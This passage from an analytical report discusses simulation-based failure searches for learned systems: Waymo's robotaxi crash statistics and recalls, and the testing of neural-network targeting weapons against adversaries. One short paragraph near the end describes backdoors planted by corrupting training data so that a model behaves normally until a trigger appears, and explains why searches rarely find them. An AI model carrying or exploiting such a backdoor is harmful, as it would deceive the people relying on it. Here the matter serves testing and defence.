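A test can also be too easy. Li and colleagues describe a car merging onto a main road at the same speed as an approaching vehicle. If the danger zone extends 5 metres on each side of the merging point, and one vehicle starts more than 10 metres further from that point than the other, they can't collide even if the merging car ignores the other vehicle. Passing this test is therefore no evidence that the car detected the other vehicle.

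The criticism of searches is persuasive when testers present raw crash counts as evidence of defects. It applies less to the experiments by Sun and colleagues, which used bins and benches that could not cut in front of the car and had to obey placement rules. Critics also need to distinguish crashes that nobody could have avoided from crashes that someone else caused. Li and colleagues restrict their tests to conditions in which other road users obey the traffic rules, but real road users often don't. Elaine Herzberg, for example, was crossing away from a crosswalk. A car that could have stopped for a jaywalker and did not has failed in a way that matters, even though the jaywalker broke the rules.

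When estimating a failure probability, testers should include even unavoidable crashes, because people can die in them, and count each crash in proportion to how often it would happen. Importance sampling does this by giving implausible manoeuvres a tiny weight. Li and colleagues accept the method for estimating failure rates but object to scores published without statistical evidence that they reflect real-world results.

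### Whether passing a hard test covers the easier ones

Li and colleagues also tested the assumption behind many test plans that a car will pass easier versions of a scenario if it passes a hard one. They worked out the hardest merges, lane changes and crossings that a car could complete safely, given its braking and acceleration, and then made them easier by moving the other vehicles further away. Five of eight open driving systems failed some easier cases after passing a harder one. Apollo did this in 3.9% of lane changes, and the four systems that use a single neural network from sensors to steering did it at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the affected scenarios.

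These results also count against the monotonicity assumption behind Arief and colleagues' upper bound. Li and colleagues found violations even in scenarios defined only by the distances and speeds of a few vehicles, where the assumption had seemed most reasonable. One of the neural-network systems merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merging point but waited when a second car followed 10 metres behind it, which should have made no difference.

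Seven of the eight systems also braked differently depending on how they had reached a given speed. When Apollo started braking at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than when it passed through the same speed while braking from 30. Positions and speeds therefore don't fully describe the state of the test. Multilevel splitting restarts runs partway through. If the simulator restores the vehicles' positions and speeds but not the driving software's internal state, the restarted car may brake differently, which would make the estimated failure probability wrong.

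The eight systems are open, and two are the built-in drivers of simulators, so these rates don't describe commercial robotaxis. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods can't provide strong enough safety guarantees unless developers design driving systems to behave consistently from the start. They find it hard to see how anyone could ensure consistent behavior in a system that is a single neural network.

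## What deployed robotaxis show about failures that testing missed

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the leading robotaxi service in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers have. In little more than a year, they have also driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes, in some cases after Waymo had released an update meant to prevent such failures.

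### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. The counts in the first three rows are derived from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals, calculated here from the counts, treat the human figure as exact and reflect only random variation in Waymo's total.

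| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

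The pedestrian figure is the most direct evidence about learned perception. Pedestrian injuries fell by more than other injuries, and they would have fallen by less if Waymo's cars often failed to brake for people on foot.

The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, against an expected 169, and these made up almost half of its injury crashes. The total includes crashes that other drivers caused. It would also include any in which a robotaxi braked for an object that wasn't there and was hit from behind, but the published counts don't list those separately.

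The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles. Waymo excludes freeways and adjusts each city's rate to match the areas where its cars drive most. The choice of benchmark matters because the benchmark rate of serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.15 in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers.

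Waymo also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates the human rate. However, it could miss some of its own serious crashes, because it identifies them from police reports and classes a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two extra serious crashes would lower the reduction in serious-injury crashes from 95% to about 91%, so a few missing reports would not change the conclusion.

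All these figures are Waymo's own, but outsiders can check part of the work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report their robotaxi crashes, and Waymo publishes a list of the reports it counted. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that one peer-reviewed study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries over 56 million miles. At today's benchmark, human drivers would have about 12 serious crashes over that distance, so an 85% reduction would mean roughly two. With so few crashes, the true reduction could range from about 40% to 98%, so the newer total is much stronger evidence.

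The Los Angeles Times independently analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). Independently checking the comparison with human drivers would also require someone outside the company to rebuild the benchmark.

### What the mileage shows about injuries and deaths

Human drivers have a serious crash about every 4.8 million miles, at the benchmark rate of 0.21 per million miles. By the rule of three, 14 million miles without one would show that a robotaxi's rate is no higher. Waymo has driven 19 times as far and had three serious crashes. Serious crashes are nearly 30 times as common in Waymo's benchmark as in Koopman and Wagner's estimate for New York taxis, which had suggested that such a test would take 400 million miles.

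The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so its headline figures don't show how many of the three crashes were fatal. If none were fatal, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the 2013 national rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. If all three were fatal, the bound rises to about 2.9. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, so it may not be the right benchmark for these city streets.

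A 95% fall in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely if a serious robotaxi crash is about as likely to kill someone as a serious crash involving a human driver. Three crashes are too few to test that assumption.

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Quartz put Waymo's total at more than 220 million miles in March 2026, so by the spring its cars were driving about 17 million miles a month. A version used for two months would cover about 34 million miles, over which human drivers would have about seven serious crashes. If that version had none, that would be good evidence that its rate of serious injuries was lower than that of human drivers. For deaths, the same record would show only that the rate was below about 9 per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate.

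### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways, which its robotaxis began using in November 2025. Its cars have since driven into lanes closed for construction several times. The best account of the first incidents is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the filing on the later ones. Waymo owns all the cars, so a recall here means the company updates their software or limits where they may drive.

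| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles. |
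| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software. Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo records eight more incidents in closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a closed lane. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files two further recalls. |

Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November to keep its cars away from closures, but the last three of the 11 autumn incidents happened three days later, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the 11.

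The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dated an incident with three cars on Route 101 to 5 November. If that date is right, those three cars belong to the earlier group of eight. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and banned them until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem. The cars could still use other streets.

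Accounts also differ on when freeway service returned and how many vehicles the later recalls covered. Waymo gave NHTSA a date of 25 June for the return of freeway driving, while Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts it in July. Some of the early driving may have been without passengers. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each of the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the June filing, so the report probably gives the figure for the wrong filing.

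Waymo had stopped freeway rides in all its US markets by the time it filed the November recalls. It was still working on a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem on 30 November, when Rivers reported on the recalls.

### What the repair covered

The June update was meant to make Waymo's cars recognise construction zones more reliably, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The company also changed how it identified planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. These changes addressed both causes the company had named, but the cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

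The update may still have helped. Waymo was expanding its freeway service over the same period, so its cars probably passed more closures in the autumn than in the spring. We know of 13 dated incidents before the update and 11 after it, but not how many closures the cars passed in each period, so the failure rate could have fallen a lot or not at all.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the service provides over half a million trips a week on surface streets. At that rate, the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November would include nearly 3 million trips, so the 11 incidents come to roughly one in 260,000 trips. That is rare by the standard of the simulation studies, most of which dealt with events that happened at least a few times per million runs. But the rate per closure, which is what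 a road worker would care about, could be thousands of times higher.

The 13 spring incidents were also clustered on three days, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same arrangement of cones, so seven cars entering construction lanes on one day are closer to one observation than to seven.

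The November recall may have been needed partly because engineers had defined the problem too narrowly. The June recall concerned construction zones, while the November one concerned closed freeway lanes in general. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the closures in the eight autumn incidents up to 6 November included lanes blocked by patrol cars or construction vehicles, as well as lanes marked with cones. A car could get better at recognising roadworks and still fail to recognise that a row of police cars has closed a lane.

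That doesn't explain the three cars that entered a coned-off construction zone on 9 November. They failed in the kind of situation the update was supposed to fix. Their failure resembles the earlier example of a detector that passes the five van scenarios its engineers used for retraining but may fail the other 25. Waymo didn't describe in its filing how it tested the update, so outsiders can't tell whether it tried the new software on closures its engineers hadn't used to develop it.

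### Errors of perception and errors of decision

A car can enter a closed lane because it fails to recognise the closure, or because it recognises the closure but drives in anyway. Waymo's June filing with NHTSA lists both causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures and drove past the signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo attributed the incidents to failures of recognition, to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both, but did not say how many incidents had each cause.

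The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 was more clearly a failure of perception. The sensors on Uber's test car detected her in time, but its perception software did not correctly predict her path for the planner.

The fault behind the flooded-road recall of May 2026 lay mainly in the driving policy (*DP* in the notation of Piazzoni and colleagues), not in the perception error (*E*). On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

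A test of the detector alone would have passed the car in that situation. To find the failure, testers needed to simulate the whole car on a flooded road and require it to stop. They also needed to vary the speed limit, because Waymo said the fault occurs on higher-speed roads.

On the day of the incident, Waymo began restricting driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix. CBS News reports that the company also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. If any of those cars entered the water after 20 April, the first restrictions were not enough. Such restrictions can work well only if someone can predict where the hazard will be.

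Waymo's other November 2026 recall involves a perception problem that measuring accuracy on individual frames would not reveal. In May, a Waymo car recognised a traffic officer's hand signal to stop at a junction and obeyed it. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and once the junction was clear the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle, Tiền Phong reports. The software had not retained the instruction to stop while the officer was out of sight.

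Like the simulated car that kept losing its link between detections of a jaywalker, this car had recognised the person correctly but lost information it needed later. A tester would have to simulate the sequence of events, with the officer disappearing from view at a particular moment. Step-by-step search methods are good at finding this sort of failure. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about six months after the collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

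Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Until they publish their findings, it is too early to count the crash as either kind of error.

### A software update that introduced a failure

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how changing one part of the software can cause problems in another. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove off before the bus had finished loading or unloading.

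In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced this to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the way and make it move off. The feature and the new prediction method could cause this failure together even if each was safe on its own.

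The fault therefore began in prediction, which is part of the perception chain, and led to a wrong decision. Waymo fixed it at the decision stage by making the duty to stay stopped for a school bus outweigh the aim of not obstructing others. This may have been the safer place to fix it, since the rule would still apply if the prediction were wrong for some other reason.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

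Lee and colleagues' method, which searches for situations where only the new version of the software fails, suits this kind of fault. It might have found the problem before release if the scenarios had included a stopped school bus and the test had required the car to stay stopped until the bus's lights were turned off. Waymo's filing doesn't show whether the company ran such a comparison, and the company's tests may have included school buses but not the conditions that triggered the behaviour.

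The fix is now in doubt. On 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo finished installing it, an NHTSA official asked the company about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported, and whether it had a suitable software fix (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A year later NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the fix had failed, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

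Waymo had told the regulator that it released the fix after "successful validation". If the inquiry confirms the later violations, that validation either missed situations in which the old fault survived or failed to detect a different fault with the same result. In the first case, the test plan needs more variants of the original scenario; in the second, it needs a search across everything that might make a stopped car move.

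### How both records can be true

Waymo's low crash rate is consistent with its repeated incidents because nearly all the incidents in the recalls ended without a collision, so they hardly appear in the crash statistics. Even if they had caused a few serious crashes, the overall comparison would be much the same.

The spring and autumn filings account for 24 dated incidents involving freeway closures, apparently without a collision. If each incident was an independent trial, the rule of three would still allow a collision in up to about 12% of such incidents. Some cars failed together in groups, so the trials were not all independent and the evidence is weaker than that. If 1 incident in 50 led to a serious crash, we would expect about half a crash from the 24 incidents, which would be hard to notice beside the 58 serious crashes that human drivers would have had on surface streets.

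An average can also hide situations where the robotaxi is more dangerous than a human driver. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five of Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes involved people pushing bicycles at night, and that human drivers would have had only one such crash over the same distance. Waymo's cars would then be five times as dangerous to those pedestrians as human drivers, but would still have 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes overall.

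One reasonable response is that the average matters most. A city that replaced human drivers with cars like Waymo's on the streets covered by these figures would probably have far fewer serious injuries, even if some of the remaining ones were strange. Banning the cars from every street because of the freeway incidents would give up that benefit. California's order preserves it by applying only to freeways, where the incidents happened and which Waymo's benchmarks don't cover.

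The incidents deserve more weight when someone uses test results to predict how the next version of the software will behave. In both the freeway and school-bus cases, Waymo knew about the failure, had recordings from its own cars and owned every vehicle that needed the update, so it was in a much better position to make a repair than most developers of safety-critical systems. Its cars still entered closed lanes afterwards, and the regulator is investigating whether they kept passing school buses. Developers who say they have fixed a failure therefore need separate evidence that the fix works.

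The incidents also support the objection from coverage, though less strongly than they might seem to. Waymo's engineers must have known about hazards as familiar as roadworks, floods and school buses. But their tests apparently lacked the right combinations of details, such as a flooded road with a 40 mph limit or an officer who disappears behind a passing car. A longer list of hazards would not have helped much unless testers also varied the details of each one.

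### What Waymo has published about testing before release

Waymo conducts a formal safety review before putting a software version on public roads, and a September 2026 post refers readers to a paper on the acceptance criteria. An earlier post, Waymo (2023), cites two kinds of simulation and test study: reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance. The reconstructions would tend to miss failures peculiar to the software, such as pulling away from a school bus to get out of its way.

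Neither the September post nor the recall filings report how many failures testing found before release, how many of those Waymo fixed, or how many first appeared on the road. The filings do show how some failures were discovered after the cars were in service. For example, field monitoring detected the first school-bus incident, and a single event led to the flood recall.

Without those numbers, the recalls show that testing missed some failures but not what share it caught. Suppose two companies each have five failures on the road that lead to recalls. One had found and repaired 995 others before release, and the other had found five. The first company's testing caught 99.5% of the failures that eventually came to light and the second's caught half, but their recall records would be identical. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim that their technology is safer than human drivers, the Los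 Angeles Times reports, and comparing their testing with Waymo's would require the same counts from each company.

Even these percentages would leave out failures that nobody has found yet. A company could estimate how many there are by having two teams search the same software separately. If one team finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all failures, there are about 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain.

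The calculation assumes that a failure that one team misses is no harder than average for the other to find. That assumption is unlikely to hold if both teams use the same simulator and neither has a scenario with a flooded road. Their lists would overlap heavily, and the estimate of how many failures neither team had found would be too low.

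## What failure-seeking tests can contribute to judging learned weapons

Some weapons use a neural network to recognise their targets, and nobody can explain in detail how such a network reaches its decisions. One proposal is to accept this and rely on testing. If a weapon has marked the right vehicle in 999 of 1,000 tests, a commander may know enough to use it.

### Whether a test record can replace an explanation

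The proposal has good precedents. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and armies trust soldiers without knowing how their brains recognise a tank. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, point out that people take in a scene instantly and without conscious thought, so we say they simply saw what was there. Engineers may also give a convincing but false explanation of why a network works, whereas a failed test is hard to dispute.

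The argument against relying on a record of success is that it doesn't show why the system succeeded, so it can't show when the system will fail. Suppose nearly all the tanks in a detector's training photographs stood on bare ground. The detector may have learned to detect large objects surrounded by bare ground. It could then pass every test on a desert range but miss tanks in a meadow. An engineer who knew what the network relied on could predict this failure without running a test. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, gives a similar example, in which a model with no training data from freezing weather becomes inaccurate in the cold. It adds that such models can't reliably detect when their input differs from their training data.

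Sparrow and colleagues conclude that black-box tests and mission results can't establish that a system's decisions are dependable. They want testers to look inside the system to tell whether a mistake came from perception, reasoning or the choice of action. They also give a precedent for trusting weapons that nobody can test enough. The military fields explosives with less than a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic accident, and relies on engineering analysis because it can't run enough trials to confirm that figure. But engineers can do that analysis because they understand how the explosive and its fuse work, so the example supports the case for looking inside the system.

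Antibiotics are also a closer match for weapons than aspirin is, because headaches don't adapt to aspirin. An antibiotic can pass all its trials and later stop working because bacteria have evolved resistance to it.

Failure-seeking tests can give testers more than a record of failures, though less than a full explanation of them. If a search finds that a detector misses a tank in a meadow, testers can put the same simulated tank on bare ground in the same light and run the detector again. A series of such comparisons could show that the ground matters, without anyone examining the network's internals, and would help predict other failures. The comparisons would reveal only the causes that the testers thought to vary.

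Lawyers who review a new weapon also have to decide how far to rely on its test record. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to determine whether using the weapon would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts its own reviews. One argument for relying on the test record is that the law governs what a weapon attacks, not how it recognises the target. An argument against is that the reviewer has to judge the weapon in the conditions where the army means to use it, and tests in other conditions don't show what it will attack there. This objection is stronger the more the battlefield differs from the test range.

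### What US policy asks of testers

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to the National Academies, the January 2023 text makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for evaluating whether the weapons it oversees have met testing standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The goal is sufficient confidence that testing and design have minimized the probability and consequences of failure. That wording sets no maximum failure probability, so officials still have to decide what probability is acceptable.

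In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, so the 2023 wording may have changed since.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It defines reliability as performing without failure under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended ones. Estimating a failure probability measures reliability, since someone must specify the conditions, while falsification is better suited to robustness.

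The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Just 15 factors with five settings each would give about 30 billion combinations.

When there are too many combinations to test them all, engineers normally test a well-chosen few and fit a smooth curve or surface to estimate the rest. Sparrow and colleagues argue that this can't guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system, because a small change in the input can produce a large change in its behaviour.

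Sparrow and colleagues also argue that random sampling won't solve the problem. They expect that even without an enemy, testers won't know which distribution to draw from. Random sampling fails for this reason, not because there are too many possible situations. The rule of three works just as well with trillions of them as with ten.

They therefore consider an efficient search for problem areas important for testing these systems, though perhaps not sufficient. The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends automated searches for outliers and for the boundary between success and failure, along with adversarial testing, in which testers probe the system as an enemy would. It cautions that the testers' assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats.

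The guidebook's advice relies heavily on simulation and on testing after the weapon enters service. Testing should continue, it says, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very infrequent. This is in effect an official acknowledgement of the objection from rarity. The guidebook's remedies include monitoring weapons in the field and using teams to try to make them fail.

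Another recommendation is runtime assurance, which relies on a simple safety monitor like the one Koopman and Wagner describe for vehicles. A weapon's monitor could block any attack outside an authorised area or after a set time. Engineers could verify the monitor by conventional methods because it needs only a position and a clock. It would limit the harm from any perception failure, including those no test had found, but it could not distinguish a tank from a tractor inside the authorised area.

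For black-box components, the guidebook recommends combining adversarial testing, instruments that record the system's internal decisions, and a structured argument for why the evidence justifies trust. It does not endorse the proposal to let test results replace an explanation.

### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The operational test office now has fewer people to do this work. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, shows that the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within about a month after the secretary of defense ordered a reorganisation in May 2025. They had recovered to 45 by January 2026. Auditors found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The office also cut the list of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025,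 for several reasons. That cut matters for learned weapons because the directive's requirement, as the National Academies quote it, covers only weapons under the office's oversight.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". A failure search needs someone who can judge whether the simulator, the limits and the failure criterion were reasonable. Without that person, people may mistake a weak search that found nothing for a strong one.

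Other changes are meant to save time. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Officials are to reuse relevant test data when deciding on comparable systems. The military services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information.

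Reusing test data makes sense for a gun whose parts have not changed. For a learned detector, it is hard to know whether a change is material, because retraining can affect behavior it was not meant to change. Testers could look for these side effects with Lee and colleagues' side-by-side search of the old and new versions. With a good simulator this could be done in days, so even a fast approval could be based on evidence.

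People who want the weapons may also gain more responsibility for testing them. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 order to develop a buying process for autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. According to the article, one task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. The task force would know a lot about how soldiers use the weapons but would also have a reason to want the weapons to pass.

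A Senate committee's draft of the annual defense act would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Liang notes that the draft's passage through Congress was uncertain, and that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.

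### The missing miles

Waymo's fleet drove hundreds of millions of miles among the same kinds of people and vehicles it would continue to encounter. No weapon gets comparable experience in peacetime. A missile test usually destroys the missile, and 30 successful firings would show only that the failure probability is below about 10%. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 firings without a failure.

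Testers can collect much more data about perception by carrying the detector on an aircraft and recording what it marks, without firing anything. These flights can show how it copes with haze, forest or farm traffic, but not how often an enemy will hide vehicles or what a town looks like after a month of shelling. Exercises help a little, and *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomous systems in its own. It also argues that Russia is already learning from every engagement in Ukraine. But an exercise uses a stand-in for the enemy, so the organisers partly decide how often events such as hiding vehicles occur.

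The army that owns a weapon can also change the conditions it is used in. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for stationary targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. If they did the same with a learned weapon, its record against buildings would be weak evidence of how well it works against moving vehicles.

Using many weapons doesn't necessarily provide many independent tests. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. Suppose an army launches 100 identical weapons in each attack, and each weapon has a 1% chance of failing. If failures are independent, an average of one weapon fails per attack. If the same unusual light causes all the failures, every weapon may work in 99 attacks and all 100 may fail in the next.

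The average is the same, but a record without failures is much weaker evidence in the second case. Ten attacks without a failure would involve 1,000 weapons, which would put the failure probability below 0.3% if the weapons failed independently. If the weapons in each attack succeed or fail together, the army has had only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

### An enemy who changes the odds

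An enemy will look for the weapon's failures and try to make them common, so the base distribution depends partly on the weapon itself. Errors in the base distribution also affect estimates for cars, but with weapons, even perfectly measured past frequencies can stop holding once the enemy responds.

Suppose a detector has to mark armoured vehicles, and, with invented numbers, it fails in only two scenarios. It mistakes a tractor under a tree for an armoured vehicle, which happens in 1 of every 50,000 encounters whatever the enemy does. It also marks a bus carrying 30 civilians if the bus stands beside a decoy in a certain position, which happens in 1 of every 100 encounters where the enemy uses decoys. If *f* is the share of encounters with decoys, the failure probability is

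*P* = 0.00002 + 0.01 × *f*.

| Share of encounters with decoys | Tractor failures per million | Bus failures per million | Most-likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 10 | Tractor |
| 1% | 20 | 100 | Bus |
| 50% | 20 | 5,000 | Bus |

A tester who assumes that decoys are rare will report the tractor as the most likely failure, and engineers may spend their time on it. Once decoys appear in more than 0.2% of encounters, the tractor is no longer the most likely failure. Adaptive stress testing would rank the failures correctly in every row of the table, but only for the decoy frequency the tester supplied.

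A random test with no failures would not rule out a high failure rate if the enemy changed tactics. With decoys in 0.1% of encounters, 10,000 random trials would produce 0.3 failures on average and have about a 74% chance of producing none. If there were none, the rule of three would put the failure probability below 300 per million. If the enemy then began using decoys in half of all encounters, the true failure probability would be 5,020 per million, about 17 times that bound.

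Testers don't have to assume how often conditions occur if they look for the worst case within stated limits. They might allow up to three decoys and any weather in which the army would use the weapon, then search for the failure that endangers the most civilians. Under those limits, the worst case is the bus, whether decoys are common or rare. The result still depends on the limits, because the worst case would have been the tractor if the testers had allowed no decoys. An enemy could also use four decoys, which this search would not cover.

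A worst case also does not show how often the weapon would fail, and nearly any detector will fail somewhere if the test allows a wide enough range of conditions. Testers can learn more by finding how extreme conditions must become before failures begin. A detector that first fails with three decoys is harder to fool with decoys than one that fails with a single decoy, and testers can make that comparison without knowing how many decoys the enemy owns.

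Rare-event simulation can help people judge a learned weapon if testers separate what the enemy chooses from what the enemy can't control. Testers estimate a failure probability for each enemy option, using a base distribution only for things like weather and ordinary traffic. In the example, the probability is 20 per million without decoys and 10,020 per million with them. If those are the only options, the enemy can't push the failure probability above about 1% by mixing them. A commander could then decide whether 1% is acceptable without predicting what the enemy will do.

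That bound fails if the enemy has an option that nobody tested. Suppose a detector has 20 failure modes and the testers have a 90% chance of finding each one. They will miss two on average, and have about a 12% chance of finding all 20. In a car, the two that remain may be too rare to matter much, but an enemy who finds either one in a weapon can use it repeatedly. An enemy who captures a weapon can also run their own failure search, perhaps with a method that the original testers didn't use.

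Backdoors are especially hard to find by searching. The National Academies describe them as attacks that corrupt the training data so that the model works normally until a particular trigger appears, and consider it intractable to test every possible trigger. Scores would also give most search programs little guidance, because the model may behave normally until the whole trigger is present. The National Academies therefore put more weight on protecting the training data and on monitoring the model's performance during operation.

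### Deciding which attacks count as failures

A weapon can fail by missing a lawful target or by marking something it should not attack. Testers need a requirement for each kind of failure, because a weapon that never marks anything would pass a test that only checks whether it avoids civilians.

Standard accuracy figures don't always show how often a weapon would mark civilians. Suppose a detector finds 99% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 1% of civilian ones. On a test range with 100 vehicles of each kind, it marks 99 military vehicles and one civilian vehicle. Among 10,000 vehicles on a road where 1 in 100 is military, it would mark 99 of the 100 military vehicles and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Half the vehicles it marked would be civilian, even though its accuracy on each kind had not changed.

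A program can count these mistakes because the simulator stores the true identity of every object. Lawfulness is harder to score. Even an attack on a real tank is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Soldiers who are surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, are protected even if they were lawful targets a moment earlier. Experienced lawyers could disagree about the same simulated attack, and the positions of the objects alone don't determine whether it is lawful.

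Testers can turn parts of the law into rules that a computer can check. For example, the weapon must never mark a vehicle displaying a medical emblem as a target, or continue an attack after an operator cancels it. A search could then look for the dust, angle or damage that makes the detector miss the emblem. One such failure would be useful evidence for a legal reviewer. Passing every rule would not show that the weapon's attacks are lawful, because the rules don't cover the judgement about excessive harm.

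People could score the cases that a program can't. Reducing the number of runs would then matter even more, because a lawyer's time is more expensive than a computer's. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each run could review the 450 runs from the earlier importance-sampling example in about 75 hours. But the search program also needs a score to guide it towards difficult cases. A crude score, such as the number of civilians nearby, would steer it away from unlawful attacks on surrendering soldiers in an empty field.

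### What secrecy does to the evidence

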